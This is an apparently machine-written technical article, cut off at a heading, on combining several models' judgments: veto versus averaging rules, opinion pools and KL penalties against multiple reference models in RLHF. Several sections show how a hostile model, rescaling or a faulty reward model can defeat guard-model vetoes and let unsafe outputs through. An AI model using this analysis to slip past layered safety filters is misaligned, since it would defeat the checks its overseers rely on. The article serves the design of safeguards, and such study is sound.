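# Veto and averaging when several models jointly decide which outputs are acceptable

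## How several models can jointly define what is acceptable

A large part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, is deciding which outputs a system may produce. Developers rarely leave that decision to a single model. They may train a new system to stay close to two older ones, or put it behind several filters once the public can use it. They then have to combine the models' judgments, and most ways of doing so are either veto rules or averaging rules. A veto rule suppresses an output if any one model strongly objects, while an averaging rule keeps an output possible if any one model strongly supports it, whatever the others return.

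### What the models return

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a program then draws one at random. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe how such a model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the softmax function turns the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary into probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the complete output. For example, if the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the pair has probability 0.1.

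A reward model scores an output with one number, which training tries to raise. A guard model classifies prompts or outputs and can block them, often with just a yes or no. These verdicts can be combined with probabilities, since "yes" multiplies an output's probability by one and "no" multiplies it by zero.

### Products and mixtures

Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, set two ways of combining probability distributions side by side, calling each contributing model an expert. A mixture, also known as a linear pool, is the weighted arithmetic mean of the distributions. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that the models give to each output y, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

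Mixture: p(y) = w₁·p₁(y) + … + wₙ·pₙ(y), with weights that sum to one

Product: p(y) = p₁(y) · … · pₙ(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs

Hinton wanted to model data that satisfy many constraints at once, not to make outputs safe. In one of his examples, one expert can ensure that the tenses in a sentence agree and another that subject and verb agree in number, so a sentence that fails either test is improbable. A mixture cannot do this well because mixing always makes distributions vaguer. *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied* (Hinton and Teh, 2001) explains the difficulty using images. An accurate mixture would need a separate component for every combination of objects that a picture might contain, whereas a product needs only experts that each penalize one kind of violation.

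Three small models show the difference. Each divides its probability among two safe outputs and one unsafe one.

| | Safe output 1 | Safe output 2 | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.067 |
| Product before rescaling | 0.0900 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Product after rescaling | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0 |

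Model C gives the unsafe output a probability of zero, so the product is also zero. The mean stays above zero because models A and B each give the output 0.10, and it would take 198 models like C alongside them to bring the mean down to 0.001. This is because a new component in a mixture can lower an output's probability only by taking some of the mixing weight, as a University of Toronto lecture slide explains.

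Sampling shows why a mixture works like a logical "or" and a product like a logical "and". To sample from the mixture, the system picks one of the three models at random and releases its output, so only one model has to produce it. For the product, another slide from the University of Toronto describes a correct but inefficient procedure in which every model draws independently, and the system releases the output if all the draws match and tries again if they don't. All three models must therefore produce the same output. With the numbers above, they match in 0.2025 of the rounds (the sum of the unscaled products), so a release takes about five rounds on average. Max Welling's encyclopedia article *Product of experts* compares the two methods to a legislature where a single member can pass a bill under a mixture or veto it under a product.

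The match with AND and OR is exact when each model spreads its probability evenly over a set of permitted outputs and gives zero to the rest. The product then covers the outputs that lie in every set, and the mixture covers those that lie in at least one. Real models assign graded probabilities, so combining them matches AND and OR only roughly, with a fair number of misses. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) trained one image model on the position of an object and another on its color, then used a classifier to check the pictures. The position model alone got the color right 20% of the time, and the color model alone got the position right 13% of the time. Their product got position right in 80% of images and color in 81%. When Du and colleagues instead combined two position models by the sum, 43% of the images had the object in the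 first place and 41% in the second.

A product can also give the highest probability to an output that no model ranks first. Suppose two models give three outputs the probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.39, 0.60). Their normalized product gives the middle output about 0.93. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) reports the same effect in a two-dimensional experiment, where two models assigned high probability to different locations and samples from their product fell on a ring of compromise points between them. Requiring strict logical agreement would have returned an empty set. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) describes the most probable output under a product as the option least objectionable to all experts, but that option isn't necessarily good.

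Multiplication also counts duplicated information more than once. Three copies of model A contain no more information than one, but multiplying them cuts the unsafe output's probability from 0.10 to about 0.005. A logarithmic pool, which is the weighted geometric mean rescaled to sum to one, avoids this and returns A's 0.10.

### Hard and soft vetoes

Model C's zero is a hard veto because no amount of support from the other models can bring the output back. A soft veto only lowers the output's probability, so other models can outweigh it. If C instead assigned (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001), the product would still give the unsafe output a probability of only about 0.00005, or one draw in 20,000. But that depends on A and B not strongly favoring the unsafe output. If both gave it 0.98 and each safe output 0.01, and C gave it 0.01 and split the rest evenly between the safe outputs, the product would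 choose the unsafe output 99% of the time.

A language model alone can apply only a soft veto, which makes an output unlikely but not impossible. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives the softmax and shows that every probability it returns is an exponential and therefore greater than zero. A hard veto requires another mechanism, such as a rule that removes certain tokens before sampling or a guard model that can block the output.

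A zero can also veto a good output. If model C had mistakenly given zero to safe output 1 as well, the product would have returned safe output 2 every time. This is why the University of Toronto slide warns against overconfident experts in a product. If every output gets a zero from at least one model, nothing is left to rescale, and the system has to abstain by returning no output or asking a person.

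### Permission and alarm

The meaning of "veto" and "AND" depends on what the models' scores measure. One guard model may report permission, the probability that an output is fine. Another may report alarm, the probability that it is harmful, which is one minus the permission. If three guards give an output permissions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the corresponding alarms are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Taking the lowest permission (0.2) is the same rule as taking the highest alarm (0.8), and a system that blocks at an alarm above 0.5 will block this output under either description.

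Take the lowest *alarm*, however, and the result is 0.1. The output goes out on the word of the most lenient guard.

The same reversal occurs in policies for yes-or-no verdicts. Blocking an output only when all guards flag it is lenient, because any one guard's approval is enough to release the output, even though requiring unanimity sounds strict. A strict policy releases an output only if every guard approves it, so a single flag blocks it.

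The result of multiplying scores also depends on whether they measure permission or alarm. The three permissions multiply to 0.144, which indicates a strong objection, while the three alarms multiply to 0.016, which suggests almost no objection. Only averaging gives the same result either way, since the mean permission of 0.633 and the mean alarm of 0.367 sum to one. If an engineer applies a product formula written for permissions to a log of alarms, one model's low alarm can get an output accepted despite another model's objection.

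### KL divergence and its two directions

Training raises a separate question of direction. Developers usually want a new model to stay near a reference model, one that the system in training pays a penalty for departing from, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all outputs. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Because p weights every term, the divergence grows large where p puts probability and q puts little, and swapping the two changes the answer.

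The KL divergence between models A and C depends heavily on its direction. KL(A ‖ C) is infinite because it includes the term 0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0) for the unsafe output, to which A assigns probability 0.10 and C assigns zero. KL(C ‖ A) is only ln(0.50 / 0.45), or about 0.105, because that output's term drops out when C assigns it zero probability.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) explains how the direction of the KL divergence affects training. The reverse divergence, KL(new ‖ reference), becomes infinite if the new model gives any probability to an output to which the reference gives zero, but it allows the new model to drop outputs that the reference supports. The forward divergence, KL(reference ‖ new), requires the new model to keep some probability on everything the reference could produce, including harmful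 outputs. With several reference models, the reverse divergence leads to a product of their distributions and the forward divergence leads to a mixture.

If C's zero probability becomes 0.001 again, KL(A ‖ C) falls from infinity to about 0.37. The penalty is now finite, so a high enough reward can outweigh it and override C's veto.

### The standard training objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well. The usual objective is to choose the distribution p that maximizes

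average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where q is the reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training, and the positive number β sets the price of moving away from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the penalty is there: without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The objective does not depend on where the reward comes from. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the same formula serves when an automatic check of correctness replaces human preference.

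The best possible p has a simple form. It is the reference probability times the exponential of the reward, rescaled:

p(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof. The objective is the average under p of r(y) + β · ln q(y) − β · ln p(y). The first two terms sum to β · ln(q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)), and q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · s(y), where s is the proposed solution. The objective is therefore β · ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ s). Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = s, so the objective is largest at p = s.

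*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The solution is also a product of two experts, so either factor can veto an output. Suppose a faulty reward model gives the unsafe output 3 points and the safe ones none, with β = 1. If model A is the reference, the unsafe output's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.69. If model C is the reference, it stays at zero. With the softened C, which gives the unsafe output a probability of 0.001, it rises to 0.02, or to 0.96 if β is lowered to 0.3. Like the softened C, a reference model with a softmax at its output gives protection only as long as β is large relative to the errors in the reward. Many practical training methods also optimize approximations to the objective, which makes the protection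 somewhat less exact.

With several reward models, the choice is still between veto and averaging, but we can average either the scores or their exponentials. Suppose two models score an output 0 and 3, again with β = 1. The lowest score is 0, the mean is 1.5, and the logarithm of the averaged exponentials is 2.36. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives this last score by treating the reward as uncertain, and shows that it never falls below the mean, which makes it optimistic. Even with the plain mean, one sufficiently low score can make an output unacceptable, because exponentiating the mean multiplies the models' contributions.

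### Where developers combine models

The choice comes up at several points between training and deployment.

| Where | What each model supplies | One model can veto | One model can license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | Distribution over outputs | Product, from reverse KL | Mixture, from forward KL |
| Imitation of a trusted person | Hypothesis about what the person would do | Lowest probability under any plausible hypothesis | Average over hypotheses |
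| Sampling whole outputs | Draws or probabilities | Release only where the models agree | Release a draw from one model picked at random |
| Decoding token by token | Distribution over the next token | Multiply the distributions | Average the distributions |
| Reward models | Score | Lowest score | Mean of exponentiated scores |
| Graders | Marks on separate criteria | One failed criterion fails the answer | One passed criterion passes the answer |
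| Guard models | Flag or no flag | Block if any model flags | Block only if all models flag |

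## What each combining rule guarantees and where it fails

Statisticians and philosophers have studied how to combine several people's probabilities, which they call opinion pooling, since at least the 1960s. Most of the rules in the table above belong to one family in that literature. Theorems show what each rule can guarantee, but none is best for every purpose. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) reports that the field has no universally accepted rule and that different rules can give very different results.

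### One family of averages

Suppose n models give one output the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and their weights w₁, …, wₙ sum to one. The Hölder mean, or power mean, combines them using an adjustable exponent α:

M = ( w₁·p₁^α + … + wₙ·pₙ^α )^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as α approaches zero, the lowest probability as α falls without limit, and the highest as α rises without limit. Raising α never lowers the result, so the five rules always come in the same order. With three equally weighted models:

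| Rule | α | Models give 0.1, 0.1, 0 | Models give 0.001, 0.001, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 0.001 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.0097 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.067 | 0.301 |
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A single zero makes the minimum, the harmonic mean and the geometric mean zero, so any one model can veto an output. Power means with a positive exponent α have no such hard veto. At α = 0.5, for example, the inputs 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give 0.044. In the arithmetic mean, a zero removes only that model's contribution, and the maximum ignores it.

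One high probability has no effect on the minimum and little effect on the harmonic mean, which with equal weights can never exceed n times the lowest probability, where n is the number of models. The geometric mean has no such cap. Raising one of three probabilities from 0.001 to 0.9 multiplies the geometric mean by the cube root of 900, or about 9.7. The arithmetic mean is always at least 1/n of the highest probability, so one model can make an output acceptable by itself, and the maximum equals the highest probability.

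These figures are for a single output. Across all outputs, the arithmetic means sum to one. Whenever the models disagree, the minimums, harmonic means and geometric means sum to less than one, and the maximums sum to more. The standard definitions therefore rescale the results to sum to one. The rescaled geometric mean is the logarithmic pool.

### Pooling event by event

In a linear pool, the pooled probability of an unsafe output depends only on the probability each model gives to an unsafe output, regardless of how the models divide the remaining probability. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, call this property independence. One argument for it is that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. Independence also simplifies the calculation and prevents anyone from shifting an event's pooled probability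 by adding other events to the list under consideration.

Only linear pools have this property and also preserve any certainty that all members share. This result holds when the list of events is closed under "and", "or" and "not" and has more than four entries.

The logarithmic pool lacks independence because its rescaling factor depends on every output. In an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), two forecasters both give a dry day a probability of 0.5. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. Their logarithmic pool raises the probability of a dry day to about 0.515. If they distinguish only between rain and no rain, it stays at 0.5.

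The effect can be much larger. Suppose two models assign probabilities of (0.89, 0.01, 0.10) and (0.01, 0.89, 0.10) to two safe outputs and one unsafe output. The geometric means are 0.094, 0.094 and 0.10, so rescaling them to sum to 1 more than triples the unsafe output's probability, to 0.35, even though the models disagree only about the safe outputs. This could easily happen with language models, since two of them may word the same safe answer differently and each give the other's wording very little probability.

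Pooling each event separately, as a yes-or-no question, avoids the problem of how to divide up the outcomes, but the logarithmic pool can then produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the linear pool, gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). This gives each event 32.5%, so the three sum to less than 100%. The linear pool gives each event one third.

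The axiom that the literature calls "zero preservation" is much weaker than a veto. As Koliander and colleagues define it, an event must stay impossible only if *every* member gives it zero probability, and the linear pool satisfies this. A veto lets a single member rule out an event, which is possible in the logarithmic pool but not in the linear pool. However, Koliander and colleagues define the logarithmic pool only for distributions without zeros, because zeros can make the pooled result zero everywhere, leaving nothing to rescale. Their theorems about it therefore strictly cover only soft vetoes.

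### Adding evidence before or after pooling

The logarithmic pool guarantees external Bayesianity, which means that if all the models receive the same evidence, updating each model and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling them first and then updating. This is useful in training, where a reward acts on a reference model much as evidence acts on a prior.

Suppose one reference model gives a safe output probability 0.8 and an unsafe output 0.2, while a second model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A reward then cuts the unsafe output's probability to a quarter before rescaling. The logarithmic pool gives the safe output a probability of 0.80 whether the engineer pools the models before or after applying the reward. The linear pool also gives 0.80 if the engineer pools first, but 0.72 if the engineer applies the reward to each model first.

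*Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof. Updating multiplies every model's probability for an output by the same factor, the likelihood of the evidence. The pool then raises each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so the likelihood's exponent is the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to one, the likelihood counts exactly once, as it would if the update came after pooling.

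Rules other than the logarithmic pool can satisfy external Bayesianity, such as the logarithmic pool multiplied by a fixed function of the output. Koliander and colleagues cite a proof that the logarithmic pool is the only rule that satisfies both external Bayesianity and the likelihood principle, under which the pooled value for an output depends, before rescaling, only on the values the models gave that output.

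Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel, who thinks it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday, and Fang, who thinks it very unlikely. When a newspaper reports that the horse won, Daniel's track record becomes better than Fang's. His opinion about today's race then arguably deserves more weight than before, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

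A linear pool can give the same result whether the models update on evidence before or after pooling, if its weights shift toward the models that assigned the evidence a higher probability. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa that gives the new weights: each is proportional to the model's old weight times the probability it assigned to the evidence. In the example with two reference models, the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.68 and 0.32, and the linear pool of the updated models becomes 0.80, the same as pooling first.

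Elkin and Pettigrew show that a rule with fixed weights can't preserve unanimous judgments, pool event by event and satisfy external Bayesianity all at once unless it copies one member. Copying one member satisfies ten of the twelve axioms in Koliander and colleagues' survey, and they conclude that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful. Such a rule would be a poor safeguard, since the system would be only as safe as the model it copied.

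### How weights dilute a veto

The proof of external Bayesianity uses weights that sum to one, and these weights also weaken soft vetoes. Suppose one of three equally weighted models gives an output a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other two give it 0.1. The geometric mean raises each probability to the power of one third, so the output's pooled probability, before rescaling, is about 460 times lower than if all three models had given 0.1. If seven more models also give the output 0.1, the exponent falls to one tenth and the reduction is only about sixfold.

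The same objection has very different effects under other rules. The arithmetic mean falls by a third with three models and by a tenth with ten. The harmonic mean falls about 33 million-fold with three and 10 million-fold with ten, so it retains most of the veto. The minimum falls by the full factor of 10⁸ however many models there are, and so does an unweighted product, in which every model has an exponent of one. A designer who trusts one model's objections more than the others' can give that model a larger weight. If it has a weight of 0.5 in a geometric mean, its objection cuts the combined value 10,000-fold, however many other models there are.

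A hard veto holds at any positive weight, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero. Dilution therefore matters most for language models, which can apply only soft vetoes.

An unweighted product restores the full strength of a soft veto, but it is not externally Bayesian for most evidence. If three models all receive evidence that favors one output over another by a factor of four, their product favors it by a factor of 64. Elkin and Pettigrew say that products are externally Bayesian whatever their weights. This is right for the evidence they consider, which only rules possibilities out, because the likelihood is then zero or one and raising it to a power doesn't change it. For graded evidence, such as a reward, the weights must sum to one.

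Full-strength multiplication is right when the models hold independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who share a prior of 50%, gather separate evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the proposition, so together they have 9 to 1, and the combined probability should be 10%. If they had instead started at 10% and each risen to the same 25%, the combined probability should be 50%.

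Koliander and colleagues give the general formula, which multiplies the distributions and divides out the extra copies of the shared prior q₀:

p(y) ∝ p₁(y) · … · pₙ(y) / q₀(y)ⁿ⁻¹

A plain product leaves out this division, so it is exact only if the prior was uniform and the models' evidence was independent. Language models trained on much of the same text are unlikely to have independent evidence.

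### How rescaling can defeat a veto

Even an undiluted veto can fail when the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose two honest models assign probabilities (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.4, 0.599, 0.001) to two safe outputs and one unsafe output. A hostile third model assigns (0, 0, 1), which vetoes both safe outputs. Rescaling then raises the unsafe output's probability to 1, even though both honest models had almost ruled it out.

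| Rule | Unsafe output after rescaling | Unsafe output without rescaling | Abstention without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 33.4% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Harmonic mean | 100% | 0.15% | 99.85% |
| Minimum | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Unweighted product | 100% | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

With rescaling, every veto rule in the table does worse than the mean. The product of the three probabilities is one in a million for the unsafe output and zero for both safe outputs, so rescaling raises the unsafe output's probability to 1. Even if the hostile model gave each safe output a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of zero, the rescaled product would still choose the unsafe output more than 99.999% of the time.

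The same thing can happen when every member is honest. A well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh involves Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence that he discussed in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (1986). When each source spreads its belief over single, mutually exclusive possibilities, the rule multiplies the sources' probabilities for each possibility and rescales the products to sum to 1. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, describes two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01, while the other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. Each doctor gives the other's favored diagnosis a zero, so the rule gives a brain tumor a probability of 1, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely. Before rescaling, the products sum to only 0.0001, which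 shows how little the doctors agree, but rescaling discards that information.

A safe veto therefore needs abstention. The system can release each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, without rescaling, and return nothing the rest of the time. The total probability of a release is then the sum of these lowest probabilities, which is the models' overlap. In the example, the overlap is 0.001, so the system releases the unsafe output 0.1% of the time and otherwise abstains.

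The system never releases an output more often than any one of the models would have produced it alone, which is a much stronger guarantee than any that rescaling allows. A single honest model is therefore enough to limit the harm, even if every other model is hostile. But a single hostile model can stop the system from releasing anything. For example, two honest models with an overlap of 0.9 would abstain only 10% of the time without the hostile model.

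The system also has to accept an abstention as final or pass the request to a person. If a program automatically draws again until it gets an output, the effect is the same as rescaling. In the example, it would release the unsafe output after about a thousand attempts on average.

Another partial remedy is to limit how far any model can lower an output's probability. If the engineer raises every probability below 0.01 to 0.01 before multiplying, the rescaled product in the example gives the unsafe output about 2% instead of 100%. But the floor also weakens the honest models' vetoes, and 2% is still 20 times the probability either of them gave the unsafe output.

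### Should one tiny probability decide a forecast?

Forecasters have long disagreed about how much one extreme probability should count, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* argues that it should count heavily. Suppose a well-informed weather model gives a hurricane a 0.1% chance of hitting a city, and a poorly informed one gives it 20%. The linear pool gives about 10% and the logarithmic pool about 1.6%. A calibrated model, one whose forecasts match how often events happen, must have good evidence to go as low as 0.1%. The linear pool loses most of that evidence because the poorly informed model's 20% dominates the average.

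The same paper links the choice of pool to the forecast's purpose. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters so that honest reporting is their best strategy. The quadratic rule, which penalizes squared error, corresponds to the linear pool. The logarithmic rule, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, corresponds to the logarithmic pool. If someone pays several experts by one of these rules and is paid by the same rule, the matching pool maximizes that person's guaranteed profit. Emergency planners need to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, so the logarithmic pool suits them. A campaign consultant looking for close races can treat a 0.1% and a 1% chance of winning as equally hopeless, so the linear pool is good enough.

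*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that an extreme probability is not proof of strong evidence. In its example, a coin is flipped 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence 10%. Anyone would give the tiny probability for an ordinary coin, so the expert who says 10% is the one claiming special knowledge.

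Bad sources are another concern in the essay. One faulty member of a large group can't move the mean probability far, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but it can move the average log odds by any amount, because log odds have no limits. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it one in a trillion, the mean is 5%, while averaging the log odds gives about one in three million. The essay argues that, for an important decision, the possibility that the first expert is right should matter more than exactly how small the second expert's number is.

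As evidence against the essay's view, one commenter simulated experts who watched the same changing process but stopped at different random times. The experts who had watched longest tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The essayist accepted that the reasons for this were compelling. But all the simulated experts were calibrated, so the result doesn't address the worry about faulty or hostile ones.

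Another commenter pointed to lottery tickets. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent buy. A reply gave a case with the same numbers where the tenth person is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them work from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right.

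The choice of combining rule can change a forecast several-fold. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities in the same analysis is 9.7%. Bates argued that ordinary averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

If the two hurricane forecasts were instead two guard models' estimates of an output's risk, 0.1% and 20%, a system that blocks outputs at a 5% risk would block this one under the linear pool, which gives about 10%, and release it under the logarithmic pool, which gives 1.6%. Having the guards report the probability that the output is acceptable wouldn't help, because the logarithmic pool of 99.9% and 80% is 98.4%, which is still a 1.6% risk. On a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool gives the most influence to whichever guard is most certain, and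 that can be the guard that approves the output, as it is here.

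## Training against several reference models

Developers who train a model against several references usually add a KL penalty for each one rather than choosing a pool directly. Averaging these penalties is equivalent to a single penalty toward one pooled distribution, which is linear or logarithmic depending on the direction of the divergence. Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, showed this for forecasts by finding the pooled forecast that minimizes the average KL divergence between it and each expert's distribution. Aminian and colleagues added a reward and solved both versions for RLHF in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. They mainly wanted to draw on the strengths of many models instead of inheriting the quirks of one.

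### The reverse penalty leads to a geometric mean

Let p be the policy, which is the model in training, and let q₁, …, qₙ be the references, with weights that sum to one. The average reverse penalty is

w₁·KL(p ‖ q₁) + … + wₙ·KL(p ‖ qₙ) = Σ p(y) · [ ln p(y) − w₁·ln q₁(y) − … − wₙ·ln qₙ(y) ]

The term ln p(y) appears only once because the weights sum to one. The other logarithms add up to ln G(y), where G(y) = q₁(y)^w₁ · … · qₙ(y)^wₙ is the geometric mean before rescaling. The average penalty is therefore

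Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / G(y) )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that G sums to less than one when the references disagree. If F is the sum of G over all outputs, then g = G / F is the logarithmic pool, and replacing G with F · g gives

KL(p ‖ g) − ln F

F does not depend on the policy, so minimizing the average penalty is the same as minimizing KL(p ‖ g). The solution for a single reference then carries over, with the pool in its place:

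p(y) = q₁(y)^w₁ · … · qₙ(y)^wₙ · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

If any reference gives an output zero probability, the policy also gives it zero probability, whatever its reward. Aminian and colleagues describe the result as covering the intersection of the references' supports.

The leftover term, −ln F, measures how much the references disagree. Suppose one reference is model C from the first section, which gives two safe outputs probability 0.5 each and the unsafe output 0. The other is a bad reference, model D, which gives the safe outputs 0.01 each and the unsafe output 0.98. With equal weights, F is about 0.14, so every policy has a penalty of at least 1.96. This minimum is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect training. The policy learns the rescaled pool even when the references have almost nothing in common, which is how rescaling defeated a veto in the previous section. If F is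 zero, every policy has an infinite penalty and the objective has no solution.

### The forward penalty leads to an arithmetic mean

With the arguments swapped, the average penalty is

w₁·KL(q₁ ‖ p) + … + wₙ·KL(qₙ ‖ p) = − Σ m(y) · ln p(y) + terms without p

where m(y) = w₁·q₁(y) + … + wₙ·qₙ(y) is the linear pool. KL(m ‖ p) also equals −Σ m(y) · ln p(y) plus a term without p. The average penalty and KL(m ‖ p) therefore differ only by a constant, and the same policy minimizes both.

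The quantity −Σ m(y) · ln p(y) is also the loss in ordinary supervised training on text the references wrote. A forward penalty therefore has the same effect as training the policy to imitate transcripts from all the references, mixed in proportion to their weights. If one reference writes harmful answers, those answers are part of the training data.

To add a reward, the developer maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(m ‖ p). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the objective, so r(y) + β · m(y) / p(y) has the same value for every output. Calling that value λ gives

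p(y) = β · m(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. There is no simple formula for λ, but a computer can find it easily for a short list of outputs. Any output that has positive probability under at least one reference has positive probability under the policy, and Aminian and colleagues describe this result as covering the union of the supports.

### The union is a minimum, not a limit

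A policy trained with the forward penalty must cover the union of the supports, but it can also go outside it. Suppose all the references always return output a, which has a reward of 0, and never return output b, which has a reward of 1. Let the reward have a weight of 10 relative to the penalty, so β is 0.1. If the policy gives b a probability of x, the forward penalty is ln(1 / (1 − x)) and the objective is

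x + 0.1 · ln(1 − x)

The slope of the objective is 1 − 0.1 / (1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.9. The objective is about 0.67 there and 0 at x = 0, so the best policy returns b 90% of the time even though no reference ever returns b.

The formula for p(y) fails in this example because m(b) is zero. It seems to give b no probability, but that policy isn't the best one. The formula is safe to use when every possible output has some probability under at least one reference. Aminian and colleagues assume "coverage" in their later theorems, which caps the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the pool's. The example violates that assumption because the ratio for b is infinite if the policy gives b any probability.

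In this two-output case, the forward penalty lets the policy put probability on b, outside the support, whenever b's reward advantage Δ exceeds β. The policy then keeps only β / Δ of its probability on a. Replacing the exact zero with a small probability, as a softmax would, hardly helps. If the references give b a probability of one in a million and Δ = 10β, the policy still puts about 90% of its probability on b under the forward penalty, compared with 2.2% under the reverse penalty. With an exact zero, the policy puts no probability on b under the reverse penalty.

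The way developers collect preferences makes this worse. In Aminian and colleagues' algorithms, people compare only answers drawn from the pooled reference, so the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers the pool would never produce. The reverse penalty keeps the policy from giving such answers, but the forward penalty allows it to give any that score well.

### What one bad reference can do

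Models C and D show how the two penalties respond to a reward. The table gives the unsafe output's probability under the best policy when the references have equal weights, β is 1 and both safe outputs have a reward of 0. As before, the softened version of C assigns the unsafe output a probability of 0.001.

| Reward for the unsafe output | Reverse penalty, C gives 0 | Reverse penalty, C gives 0.001 | Forward penalty, either version of C |
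|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (faulty reward model) | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| 0 | 0% | 18% | 49% |
| −3 | 0% | 1.1% | 14% |
| −10 | 0% | 0.001% | 4.7% |

Under the forward penalty, D alone is enough to keep the unsafe output possible. A reward model that correctly gives the output a low score can make it less likely, but its probability falls only roughly in inverse proportion to R, the gap between its reward and the highest reward. The policy still gives the output a probability of at least m(y) · β / (β + R). Reducing that probability to 0.1% would take a reward of about −490. Under the reverse penalty with the softened C, a reward of about −5.4 is enough, because the reward affects the probability through an exponential.

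The same exponential lets a faulty reward override a soft veto. If a reference assigns an unsafe output a probability k times lower than a safe one, its veto is equivalent to w · β · ln k points of reward, where w is the reference's weight. For the softened C, k is about 500, so the veto is equivalent to 3.1 points when β is 1 and only 0.31 when β is 0.1. The weight dilutes the veto here as it does in any geometric mean.

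Objections to complete answers can carry far larger penalties than objections to single tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small even when no token has zero probability. If k were 10²⁰, the objection in the example would carry a penalty of 23 points at β = 1. But the penalty applies just as heavily to a harmless answer that the reference would have worded differently.

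A limit on the total divergence gives some protection, though less than it may seem. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) shows that a model's rate of harmful output can exceed its reference's by at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between them. If a reference is harmful 0.1% of the time and the divergence is 0.02, the bound allows a rate of 20.1%. The bound is very loose for rare harms, since a direct calculation with KL(policy ‖ reference) gives a maximum of about 1.2%. With several references, however, the increase is measured from the pool's rate of harmful output. For the softened C and D, that rate is 18%, although C alone would produce the unsafe output only 0.1% of the time.

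### The harmonic-mean reference

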